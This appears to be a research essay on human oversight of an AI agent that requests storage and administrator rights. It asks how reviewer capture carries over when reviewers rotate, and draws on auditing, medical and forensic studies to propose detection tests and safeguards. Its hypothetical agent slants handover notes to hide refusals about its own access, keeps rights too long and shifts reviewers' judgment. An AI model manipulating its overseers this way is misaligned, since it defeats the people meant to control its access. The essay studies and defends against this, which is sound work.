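H can use risks, faults and reasons for refusals to decide what to check. Reasons for approvals and general opinions carry more of the agent's influence because they mostly indicate what H doesn't need to check, though they save time when they are right.

A company could pass on the warnings and withhold the reassurances, but this would not completely separate knowledge from influence. If D has stopped noticing that the agent keeps its rights too long, D will leave that problem off the list of open risks, and H will probably take the short list as good news.

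D also knows things that never get written down. In *Managing Turnover*, their plan for a study of World Bank staff, Heinzel and Tobin stress how hard it is to document knowledge gained from experience and relationships. D may sense that a request is odd without being able to say why. H could learn this by working beside D for a few weeks, but would also pick up D's habits.

### What changed when audit partners rotated

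Auditors have faced this conflict for decades. Many countries require audit firms to replace the partner who leads a company's audit after five to seven years, although the firm can usually keep the client. This resembles replacing D while the rest of the team, the logs and the agent stay.

The best evidence that rotation helps comes from Chinese records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) reports that adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first.

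A fresh perspective could explain the rise under the successor, but not the rise under the departing partner, since nobody new had taken over yet. For that, Lennox and colleagues point to a form of peer review, in which a partner who knows that a successor will soon see the files would rather correct an error than have the successor find it. D might take more care in the last quarter for the same reason, but only if D expects H to look at old approvals rather than read one page and start on the queue.

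The number of adjustments also depends on how many errors companies make in their draft accounts, so more adjustments don't necessarily mean better auditing. Still, it isn't obvious why companies would make more errors just before and just after a change of partner.

American data are less encouraging. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014 using data from the national audit regulator. The clients they focused on made up about 46% of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and 85% of total market value, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term, and a new partner brought little benefit. After a mandatory rotation, audits took more hours while fees fell, so the audit firms seem to have absorbed the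 cost of the new partner's learning.

Evidence from Australia looks similar. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) analysed 25,756 yearly records from Australian companies between 2004 and 2023. Accruals are the adjustments accountants make when income or costs belong to a different period from the cash payment. The quality of these adjustments did not change after a new partner took over within the same audit firm, or over the rest of that partner's term.

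Long service may do little harm in auditing, or the five-year limit may work because it moves partners on before they lose their independence. Data gathered under the limit cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because no partner in the data stays for ten years. Some older research supports the limit. Biswas and colleagues cite studies from before Australia introduced it in 2004, which found lower audit quality when partners had served for more than seven years. One of those studies found the decline specifically among smaller audit firms.

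Opposite effects can also cancel out and leave the average unchanged. Research on restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, suggests this may be happening. Biswas and colleagues describe a study of 568 observations, which found that companies discovered more old errors after a change of partner. CPA Practice Advisor reports that restatement announcements were also more frequent in the first two years after a rotation in the data from Gipper and colleagues. But a study of 171 mandatory rotations found limited evidence that accounts audited early in a new partner's term were more likely to need correcting later. These findings are compatible, because a new partner can catch the predecessor's mistakes and still make new ones.

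Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. But they could not observe when partners changed, so they assumed that the change came exactly five years after a company hired a new audit firm. Biswas and colleagues found that most partners in Australia rotated before the five-year limit. If American partners did the same, Litt and colleagues dated many of the changes wrongly.

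The successor's background seems to matter too. *Mandatory Partner Rotation and Audit Quality* uses internal records from one large audit firm. Audit quality in the year of rotation rose at the firm's larger offices and was lower at its smaller ones, and it rose when the incoming partner had expertise in the client's industry. A company with only four people who understand its storage systems may, like a small audit office, have nobody suitable to rotate in.

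### Meeting the client before taking over

Partner rotation is often more gradual than the rules suggest, which may be why it changes so little. *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations* (Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 American audit partners, who described rotation as a long process rather than a single event. Biswas and colleagues explain that in the year or years before the handover, the firm introduces the next partner to the client as a "relationship partner" who makes no audit decisions. This keeps the firm's relationship with the client going and lets the newcomer learn about the client from the outgoing partner.

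Dodgson and colleagues interpret this through social exchange theory, which holds that people come to feel obliged to return favours. A relationship partner can build up goodwill for a year before having to refuse the client anything. By then, refusing is socially harder than it would be for a stranger. The bribery experiments prevented such goodwill from building up by matching people with partners they could not recognise.

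The interviews also showed that firms typically do not choose successors at random. An earlier version of the study, *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Audit Partner Transitions*, lists client pressure among the factors firms weigh when planning a rotation. The head of infrastructure might likewise look for someone who gets on well with the agent, and so choose the candidate least likely to question it.

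Gipper and colleagues also found evidence of shadowing, in which the incoming partner follows the outgoing one before taking over. This could explain their flat averages, if early contact prevents both the mistakes of an unprepared newcomer and the insights of an independent one. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) similarly suggests that gradual handovers may limit what a new partner can change. The explanation is plausible, but the averages would be just as flat if it mattered little who the partner was.

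American rules restrict authority over an audit more tightly than contact with the client. Under guidance reproduced by PwC (2003), a lead partner can serve for five years and must then stay away for five. A relationship partner who does not lead the audit can serve for seven years and must stay away for only two.

Some audit partners return to their former clients once their time away is over. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that returning partners treated these clients more favourably than other partners did, judging by their audit opinions. Clients were also more likely to get their old partner back if the auditors had required larger adjustments shortly before that partner became eligible to return. This pattern is consistent with clients asking for a more lenient partner, though it does not prove that they did. The storage team could face the same temptation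 if H refuses many requests and delays pile up, since bringing back D, who "knows the system", would look like a practical solution.

A new reviewer, H, could similarly shadow D for a month before making any decisions. That month would fall at the end of D's term, when D is most experienced but also, quite possibly, most captured, because the agent has had the longest time to shift D's judgment.

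### What a departure costs

Many organisations rotate staff despite the drawbacks. Heinzel and Tobin found references to rotation in the public documents of 45 of the 54 main international organisations working in development. The World Bank expects staff to stay in an assignment for at least three years and to look for another by the fifth. After seven years, managers help to move them.

The bank's projects suggest that losing continuity does harm. Each has a task team leader, who supervises spending and deals with the borrowing government. Heinzel and Tobin cite two earlier studies that associated changes of leader with weaker project results. Their own earlier research linked unexpected departures to worse procurement practices and more complaints to the bank's inspection panel. They argue that borrowers and contractors can take advantage of the gap in supervision. The link could also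 run the other way, since a leader may quit because a project is failing.

In an experiment designed to separate the causes, bank staff judge the prospects of four invented projects. The descriptions vary at random in whether the leader left without warning or in a planned rotation, and in whether the successor got full documentation and a field visit or hardly any documents. The experiment can show which kinds of departure staff expect to do damage, though their expectations may be wrong.

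Planned rotation should be less disruptive because the departing overseer has time to prepare. But a strategic agent that knew the date could choose when to slant its notes. Surprise rotation would prevent that timing, but it would also give the new overseer a worse handover.

The best evidence that a good handover reduces the harm from changing staff comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014) taught junior doctors at nine hospitals a method called I-PASS, in which the doctor going off duty describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what still needs doing and says what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took no longer than before. The study compared results before and after the training, so other improvements at the hospitals may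 have contributed.

An I-PASS handoff includes much of what H needs, especially open risks and what to do about them. The trial measured errors but did not examine whether the receiving doctors came to judge patients more as their colleagues did. Repeating an account back helps a listener understand it and may also make it more convincing. Doctors can soon see from a patient's condition that an account was wrong, whereas H may wait months for similar evidence from the storage system.

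Nuclear inspection is closer to an overseer's daily work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant site. They work daily alongside the people they inspect and can normally stay for no more than seven years. Specialists from the commission's regional offices also inspect the plants. The residents know their plant well, while the visiting specialists have less reason to share its habits. A company could split oversight in a similar way, with long-serving reviewers for daily requests and occasional outside reviewers for risky ones. The seven-year limit is a policy choice, though, so it isn't evidence that capture takes seven years to develop.

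### One at a time or all at once

The company has to decide whether each reviewer should overlap with their successor, and whether to replace the four reviewers one at a time or together. At present, D and H don't overlap, but the company replaces reviewers one at a time, so H still works with E, F and G.

Staggering reviewer replacements spreads inexperience out over time. Suppose each risky request goes to two of the four reviewers and takes effect only if both approve it. A newcomer misses half of the requests that deserve refusal during the first three months, and a fifth after that. If the company replaces one reviewer each quarter, exactly one of the four is always a newcomer, and half of the possible pairs include that person. Those pairs let through 10% of the bad requests (0.5 × 0.2), and the others let through 4% (0.2 × 0.2), for an average of 7%.

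If the company instead replaces all four every January, every pair lets through 25% of bad requests until April and 4% for the rest of the year. The average is 9.25%, although the total amount of inexperience is the same. A bad request is also more than six times as likely to get through in the first quarter as in any other, which would matter a lot if the agent, or anyone else, could choose when to make one.

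Auditing fits this pattern. Gipper and colleagues found that transitions seemed more disruptive and more likely to affect quality when several members of the audit team started with a client together. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) examined audits signed by two partners and found partial support for a positive effect of staggered rotation on audit quality, compared with no rotation.

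The calculation assumes that reviewers miss bad requests independently, but H learns what to ignore from E, F and G. If H eventually overlooks exactly what E overlooks, a bad request has a 20% chance of getting past both instead of 4%. Staggering keeps experience in the team, but it also makes a shared blind spot more likely to last. The norms in the dark-room experiments likewise persisted while newcomers arrived one at a time.

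Replacing all the overseers removes the colleagues who would teach newcomers the norm. The closest equivalent in auditing is a change of audit firm. Federsel found that new audit firms in Europe took a fresh look at key audit matters, the issues an auditor's report singles out as most important, and suggests that a new firm escapes the old one's standard habits. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, quality did not improve in the first year after a change of firm, but it rose significantly over the next four. The new teams seem to have been independent but needed time to learn the job.

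Companies that change auditors may differ from those that stay, so the change of firm may not have caused the later improvement. A new audit firm also brings its own methods and training. Four new reviewers would bring neither if the agent had written their handover notes and the company's rules had stayed the same.

### How long one reviewer should serve

The best length for a term depends on how quickly capture grows and how much harm a newcomer's inexperience does. A simple formula for a single post measures both in mistakes. Each newcomer makes L extra mistakes while learning. Capture leads to bad approvals, and their monthly number rises by k for every month the same person stays. A share c of this rise, the carry-over, remains after each handover.

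1. Over a term of T months, the newcomer's mistakes average L/T a month.
2. Capture adds kT to the monthly number of bad approvals by the end of the term. After many terms, the level that each successor starts with settles at kT × c/(1 − c).
3. During the term the reviewer adds to that level steadily, so the average over the term is higher by half of kT.

Adding these together gives

monthly cost = L/T + kT(1/2 + c/(1 − c))

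A longer term reduces L/T and increases the cost of capture. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √( L / (k(1/2 + c/(1 − c))) )

In this example, a newcomer makes six extra mistakes (L = 6), and a reviewer's monthly bad approvals rise by one every two months (k = 0.5). Both numbers are invented. The carry-over values come from the dark-room experiments, with zero added for comparison.

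| Carry-over (c) | Best term | Mistakes per month at the best term | Mistakes per month with one-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 months | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.28 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.73 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 19.7 |

The best term gets shorter as rotation gets less effective, because handovers are the only thing in the formula that removes capture. If each handover removes just 27% of it, the company needs more of them.

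Reducing carry-over can prevent as many mistakes as drastically shortening terms. With one-year terms and a carry-over of 0.73, the post produces 19.7 mistakes a month. Cutting the term to 1.9 months lowers this to 6.2. Keeping the one-year term but cutting carry-over to 0.28 lowers it to 5.8, because average capture falls 3.6-fold.

Reducing carry-over usually means that H receives less from D, which makes H's first months harder. According to the formula, if the company always chooses the best term, cutting carry-over from 0.73 to 0.28 is worthwhile as long as L stays below about 21 mistakes, 3.6 times the original 6. Withholding D's general opinions might raise L to 10, and the company would still gain. If it also withheld the known faults and H made 25 extra mistakes, the company would have done better to let H read everything.

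### Where the formula fails

The two carry-over values describe groups of four in which every member had been replaced, and carry-over may differ for a single post. H joins three colleagues who already share the norm, so carry-over for H's post could be higher than 0.73. An overseer who works alone might inherit much less.

The formula also assumes that carry-over does not depend on term length. An overseer with only two months in the job and a queue to clear will probably rely more on notes and colleagues than one with a year. Suppose carry-over is 0.28 with one-year terms. Switching to two-month terms would reduce monthly mistakes from 5.8 to 3.9 if carry-over stayed at 0.28, but would increase them to 6.2 if greater reliance on notes raised carry-over to 0.73.

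People with short terms may also put less effort into learning. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) makes this prediction about Italy, where an audit firm can keep a client for nine years but a partner can stay for only seven. If one partner serves all seven, the next has just two and therefore has less reason to get to know the client. American partners interviewed for a study that Biswas and colleagues cite thought they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. An approval job is surely quicker to learn, but with terms of 1.9 months the post might never have a fully trained reviewer. A reviewer who does not understand the storage system also depends more on the agent's explanations, so k could rise.

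Capture may not grow steadily either. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, a number that H could receive in a day. If most of the damage happens in the first week, replacing H every two months instead of every year barely reduces it and makes the company pay for six times as many newcomers. But in the older Australian research, quality fell only after seven years. With that pattern, a formula that assumes steady growth from the first month would give terms far too short.

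Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A nervous newcomer may refuse harmless requests, which wastes an hour each time, while a captured reviewer may approve the deletion of an archive. If a mistake caused by capture does ten times as much harm as one caused by inexperience, k is in effect ten times as large, and the best term is about a third as long.

The formula also leaves out the peer review effect. If expecting a successor makes reviewers more careful, as Lennox and colleagues believe it did for Chinese audit partners, more frequent handovers would bring more of these careful periods. That would favour shorter terms, provided H has the time and authority to reopen some of D's approvals.

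## How to detect influence that has survived a rotation

Reviewer D refused 3% of the agent's storage requests, and reviewer H, who is most of the way through a year in the job, has also refused 3%. We cannot tell from the approval log whether both reviewers judged soundly or H overlooks the same bad requests that D overlooked.

A change in the rate would be almost as hard to interpret. H might refuse more requests because H is new and cautious, or fewer because the agent has started asking for less. To find out whether influence carried over, the company can remove one possible source of it and see whether H's decisions change. It can also compare H's decisions with correct answers that came from neither the team nor the agent.

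### Deciding old requests again

The company can take a sample of D's old requests, remove D's decisions and any sign of the outcomes, and give the requests to a reviewer who has not read the handover note. If this reviewer refuses many requests that D approved, and H is still approving similar ones, then D's standard was probably too loose and H has probably inherited it.

The main difficulty is that people change their minds for no particular reason. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 fingerprint examiners each repeat 25 comparisons they had made about seven months earlier, without telling them these were repeats. The examiners repeated only about 90% of their decisions that two prints did or did not match. The prints were deliberately difficult, so decisions on routine storage requests should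 vary less.

Because D approved nearly everything, even a little noise in a second review would noticeably raise the refusal rate. If a second reviewer reversed 10% of D's 400 decisions at random, about 39 approvals would become refusals, but only one refusal would become an approval. The refusal rate would rise from 3% to about 12% even if nobody had been influenced. Two reviewers working separately would greatly reduce the problem, since chance alone would lead both to refuse only about four of the requests that D approved.

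Time pressure can also be mistaken for influence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends giving evaluators enough time and resources to find the right answers to historical cases, then comparing those answers with what overseers catch under a normal workload. This is a good way to produce an answer key, but if the evaluators refuse more than D did, D may simply have been in a hurry. Another group of evaluators, working at D's pace and without D's notes, would help to separate haste from influence.

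### Withholding the note at random

A randomised test can show whether the handover note changes decisions. A trial led by Joann Elmore, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), did this with 149 doctors who diagnose skin biopsies. Each doctor judged 18 biopsies and judged them again at least a year later. In the second round, the researchers showed the doctor another specialist's real diagnosis for a random subset of the biopsies. This diagnosis was always either more or less severe than the doctor's own first one.

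Doctors who saw a more severe earlier diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own as doctors who saw none. Those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs. Doctors who saw no earlier diagnosis also changed their minds sometimes, and comparing the groups removes that noise. The pattern was similar among doctors who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so asking H about influence would not be an adequate substitute for the test.

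The trial varied what each doctor saw from case to case. If the company instead gave the note to H and withheld it from G, any difference between them might only reflect their personalities. Once H has read a page, the company cannot test how H would decide without having read it, but it could attach D's decisions on similar requests to a random half of new requests. If H approves more often when D's decisions are visible, the record is influencing H.

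That influence may be good, since a useful note ought to change decisions. The biopsy trial could check whether it was, because the researchers had a reference diagnosis for every case. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, even doctors whose first diagnosis had been correct were nearly twice as likely to raise it after seeing a more severe one. The test can also miss influence. If E has already told H that storage requests are fine, hiding D's decisions will make little difference.

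Some forensic laboratories use a simpler version. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes 40 cases in which the laboratory hid them. The two examiners disagreed in eight of those cases and settled every disagreement by discussion. Without a figure for disagreements when the notes are visible, nobody can say how much hiding them mattered. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026), Scurich and Albright argue that a second examiner who knows the first one's decision tends to reinforce mistakes and make them look confirmed. They want laboratories to hide the first decision, but acknowledge that the benefit still needs research.

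### Seeded cases before and after the change

The company could plant the same mix of bad requests in D's queue before the rotation and in H's afterwards. If H is merely inexperienced, H should miss bad requests of every kind. If H catches most of the planted deletions but misses the planted requests for administrator rights, just as D did, H may have inherited D's gap. Requests for administrator rights might also just be harder to judge, so an outsider should review the planted requests too.

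Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, bombs or knives into the scans of passengers' bags, and tell screeners at once whether an item they spotted was one of these. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years.

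Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they did on a more realistic test, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. The model's estimates imply that a screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images would catch about 85%. Screeners did better on the planted images than on the real items, so the method is better for comparing screeners than for measuring how many real threats they would catch.

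Measuring one person also takes many images. With about 100 images per screener, 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, which was enough for a rough comparison. Reaching 90%, which is preferable when a score affects someone's job, took 481 images on average. Anthropic's planted-command experiment used one command per tester, so its results could be used to assess the group but not any individual.

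The airport's scores became less informative over time. By the last half-year, a rough comparison took 189 images instead of 93, because most screeners scored near the maximum. They may have improved or come to recognise the images. A company that reused its planted requests would face the same uncertainty, and its before-and-after comparison would favour whichever reviewer had seen them more often.

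Screeners can also spot a planted image because it looks artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. But it estimates that removing the flaws that made detection easier would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

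The Houston laboratory plants whole test cases, which make up about 5% of its workload. Analysts recognised 51 of the first 901 as planted, some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. The programme needs about two full-time staff. The analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which is reassuring about the laboratory but means the cases can't be used to rank its analysts. Scurich and Albright describe how much results depend on a test's difficulty. In a commercial test of firearms examiners in 2023, 98% correctly ruled out a bullet from an obviously different type of gun. For three bullets from a more similar gun, only about a third of answers were correct eliminations, and 19% were false matches.

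Good records can help overseers detect a planted request, even a convincing one. It would appear in the approval log but not in the agent's own record of its requests, so anyone who compared the two could find it, including the agent when it drafts the next note.

Planting bad requests may also make H more alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found targets less often when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. H will therefore probably catch a larger share of bad requests in a queue with many planted ones than in the ordinary queue. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that reviewers also behave differently when they suspect a test. They still recommend using seeded flaws to check the people who review AI agents' work at the leading developers. Researchers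 have tested some of those companies' automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who take over from the monitors.

### Checking the note against the log

Comparing the agent's handover note with the raw log would show that the note omitted nine of D's 12 refusals. The company can then check whether the omitted refusals have something in common. Here, all nine were about administrator rights. If the agent had chosen at random which three refusals to keep, the chance of omitting exactly these nine would have been 1 in 220.

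The choice was therefore almost certainly not random, but the agent may have followed a harmless rule, such as leaving out refusals that later became approvals. A slanted note also doesn't prove that H believed it. Even a note that matches the log can pass on influence if D had stopped asking questions.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing agents with tasks whose right answer is known, such as summarizing a file that somebody has deliberately deleted. The company could adapt this by adding invented refusals to a copy of the log and asking the agent to draft a note from it. It could include some refusals that concern the agent's own access and some that don't, then see which kind the agent leaves out more often.

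### Reviewers who have never worked with the agent

The dark-room experiments could measure how much of a planted norm survived because some groups had never had a plant. The company's equivalent is a group of qualified people who have never worked with the agent or its reviewers, such as storage engineers from another division. If the old team, the new team and these outsiders all judge the same kinds of seeded requests, their results give an estimate of carry-over:

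c = (new team − outsiders) / (old team − outsiders)

Suppose the old team approved 80% of the bad requests, the new team approves 65% and the outsiders approve 30%. Carry-over is then (65 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.7. If each group judged 50 bad requests, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 0.4 to 1. Under the earlier formula, u/(1 − c), the long-run shift could then be anything from less than twice the influence added in each term to growth without limit. The estimate would show that some influence had survived, but not whether it would keep building up.

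The outsiders are an imperfect standard. They don't know the company's systems and may refuse harmless requests, so those refusals need counting too. Experts also disagree with each other. In Ulery and colleagues' first test, at least 90% of the examiners agreed on only 73% of the pairs of prints that did match. A gap between the team and one outsider means little unless it is clearly larger than the gap between two outsiders.

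The outsiders should work from the raw logs or from a neutral description of each action, because the agent's own explanations can persuade them as well. If most of the judges come from the team, the company should also not use the majority view as the answer key, because a blind spot shared by the whole team would then count as correct.

### Tracing the evidence behind a rule

To check the head of infrastructure's rules for the agent's influence, someone can list the reasons for each change and trace where each reason came from. Suppose the head exempted storage rights from review because reviewers had refused no requests for them in six months and because reviews took 200 hours a year. The first reason rests on decisions that the agent's requests and notes may have shaped, and the second may be the agent's own estimate. Someone can then check whether the case for the exemption still holds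 without anything the agent supplied or could have shaped.

To check whether a rule depends on the agent, overseers can trace the documents that support it and set aside any that came from the agent. If nothing is left, the rule depends on the agent, but it may still be a good rule. The trace would miss any influence that left no document, such as a persuasive conversation.

It also matters who chose the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option picked that option 86% of the time. They do not say how often people would have picked it anyway. They suggest planting flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how often the people in charge override them. This could work for a committee that makes decisions every week. A head who considers five rule changes a year would see too few planted proposals to give a reliable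 rate, and would probably remember each one.

### Watching how reviewers work

A company can also look for warning signs in reviewers' behavior. Mitchell and colleagues describe several measures that use data the approval software could collect.

**Review time.** If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. The first week after a rotation is especially informative. Reviewers who learn the job by doing it speed up gradually, so if H clears requests for administrator rights in under a minute from the start, H got that standard somewhere else, possibly from the note or from E, but possibly from ten years in a similar job.

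The **override rate** is how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent. A decline may mean that the reviewer is deferring more or that the agent has improved. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI models to build and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the agent's measured error rate. If an independent check finds that 8% of requests deserve refusal, a reviewer who refuses 3% must be wrongly approving at least 5% of all requests. Even a reviewer who refuses 8% could be refusing the wrong ones.

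**Requests for evidence.** How often reviewers ask for more information on high-stakes requests does not measure the quality of their questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not have revealed them.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Such a change might show that the agent adapts to inattentive reviewers, but it could also occur because the requests that arrive late in the day are different.

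All of this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could collect the data to protect oversight and later use it to decide who gets promoted. Reviewers can also game the measures. H could leave each request open for three minutes while answering email, or refuse two harmless ones a week to keep the override rate up. Results on seeded cases are harder to fake, but they can create incentives too. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and the Houston laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to analysts who recognise a planted case. The laboratory gets useful reports of its own mistakes this way, but Hundl and colleagues say the gift card also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

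### How many cases it takes

Many of these tests compare two percentages, such as the 3% of requests that H refuses and the 8% that a reviewer without the note would refuse. With two groups of equal size, the number of cases needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For 3% and 8%, the formula gives 0.901²/0.05², or about 325.

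| Shares to tell apart | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% and 5% of requests refused | about 1,500 |
| 3% and 8% of requests refused | about 325 |
| 3% and 15% of requests refused | about 90 |
| 60% and 90% of seeded cases caught | about 32 |

At 400 storage requests a year, H needs nearly ten months to judge 325. If the company shows D's decisions on a random half of the requests, the test needs 650 in total, and H will leave before it ends. Including all four reviewers would shorten the test to about five months.

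Pooling the four reviewers' decisions is a poor way to make a simple before-and-after comparison, because only one reviewer has changed. If H refused 8% of requests and the others still refused 3%, the team's rate would rise only to 4.25%. Detecting that rise would take about 3,500 requests on each side of the change, or more than two years of the team's storage work.

It helps to have two people judge the same requests. If the stricter reviewer refuses every request the other refuses, plus some others, about 155 requests are enough. Real reviewers are less consistent, so the true number will be higher. H's decisions are evidence about only one successor, however many there are, so they cannot show what rotation does in general.

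Seeded cases work in smaller numbers because everyone should refuse them, so a decline in attention changes the result substantially. Even so, if 5% of H's storage requests were planted, H would see only 20 planted storage requests a year. At the same rate, H's 50 daily requests of all kinds would include 32 planted ones in about 13 working days, but few would concern storage. Airport screeners needed 481 for a dependable individual score, which would take H 192 working days to reach, more than three quarters of H's term.

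These comparisons don't work for rare, serious requests. If the agent asks twice a year to delete the last copy of an archive, 32 planted requests would equal 16 years of real ones, and H would soon notice. H could judge them in an announced exercise, but people tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested. For the two real requests, the company could ask a second person to judge each one from the raw logs, without seeing H's decision, the handover note or the agent's explanation. One disagreement would not prove that D's influence had survived, but it would give the company a reason to investigate before allowing the deletion.

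## Ways to stop influence passing on, and their limits

If the tests show that H has inherited D's blind spot about administrator rights, the company can lower the carry-over (c), so that less of D's shifted judgment reaches H. It can also lower the new influence (u) that the agent and its surroundings add while H is in the job. The long-run shift is u / (1 − c), so lowering either one reduces it, but few safeguards lower both by much.

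### Reading the log before the note

H can weaken the note's influence by judging some of D's past requests before reading it. On the first morning, the approval software shows H all 12 requests that D refused, mixed with 40 chosen at random from those D approved, and hides D's decisions and the agent's explanations. H marks each request "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" and writes a short reason before opening the note. At three minutes a request, this takes just over two and a half hours. If 5% of D's approvals were mistakes, the sample has a nearly 90% chance of containing at least one, although H may not yet know enough to recognise it.

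*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading order changes an AI summary's influence. The researchers had 278 Americans rate products after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. They randomly assigned which came first and made each source either favourable or unfavourable. Their estimates imply that the summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by 0.4 when they read it second. The reviews had about the same effect in either position.

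This supports starting with the log, but less strongly than the averages suggest. Unfavourable summaries produced most of the effect, but handover notes are usually reassuring. A favourable summary moved opinions by about 0.3 points when it came first and 0.15 when it came second, perhaps because people who had already read the seller's description had little room to become more positive.

The "unsure" option matters because people rarely use it once they have advice. In one experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge about 35% of the time without AI advice and about 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. H should also finish the sample before starting the queue. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave an AI's advice about as much weight as their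 own first assessment, and that time pressure strengthened the effect.

### Experiments on deciding first

H could also commit to a view on each risky request before reading the agent's explanation, which would reduce both new and carried-over influence. Several experiments have tested steps like this.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some designs showed the advice and its explanation immediately. Others made people think first by requiring a decision before the advice appeared, imposing a 30-second wait, or hiding the advice until they clicked for it.

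| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice after a decision, wait or click | 27% | 57% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |

Friction reduced the harm from bad advice but did not improve the overall result, so people apparently lost some of the benefit of good advice. The three kinds of friction did not differ reliably, so the study does not show that deciding first worked better than the other two. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

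Experts behave somewhat similarly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other 11 saw the AI's immediately. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others, and took no longer. On findings that experts seldom dispute, those who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96%. Both the differences and the groups were small.

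Committing to a judgment first also made the radiologists less willing to change it. After seeing the AI's results, they changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the AI. When they had spotted a serious finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% in the other group. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Once H has taken a position, H might likewise dismiss a valid warning from D, so the company should send any serious disagreement between H's first view and D's record to someone else.

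If the advice is good enough, hiding it until people have formed their own opinion may do more harm than good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 doctors worked on difficult cases with an AI. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, so people don't always dislike deciding first. These doctors were volunteers, though, and the tool gave them a comparison of the two opinions in return for their effort.

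Requiring people to put more effort into some decisions can also lead them to put less into others. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that people who had to write their own answer first found it tiresome and relied on the AI more when they didn't have to. It recommends requiring this only when the AI is not highly confident. For H, the risk of the action is a better trigger, because the confidence estimate also comes from the agent.

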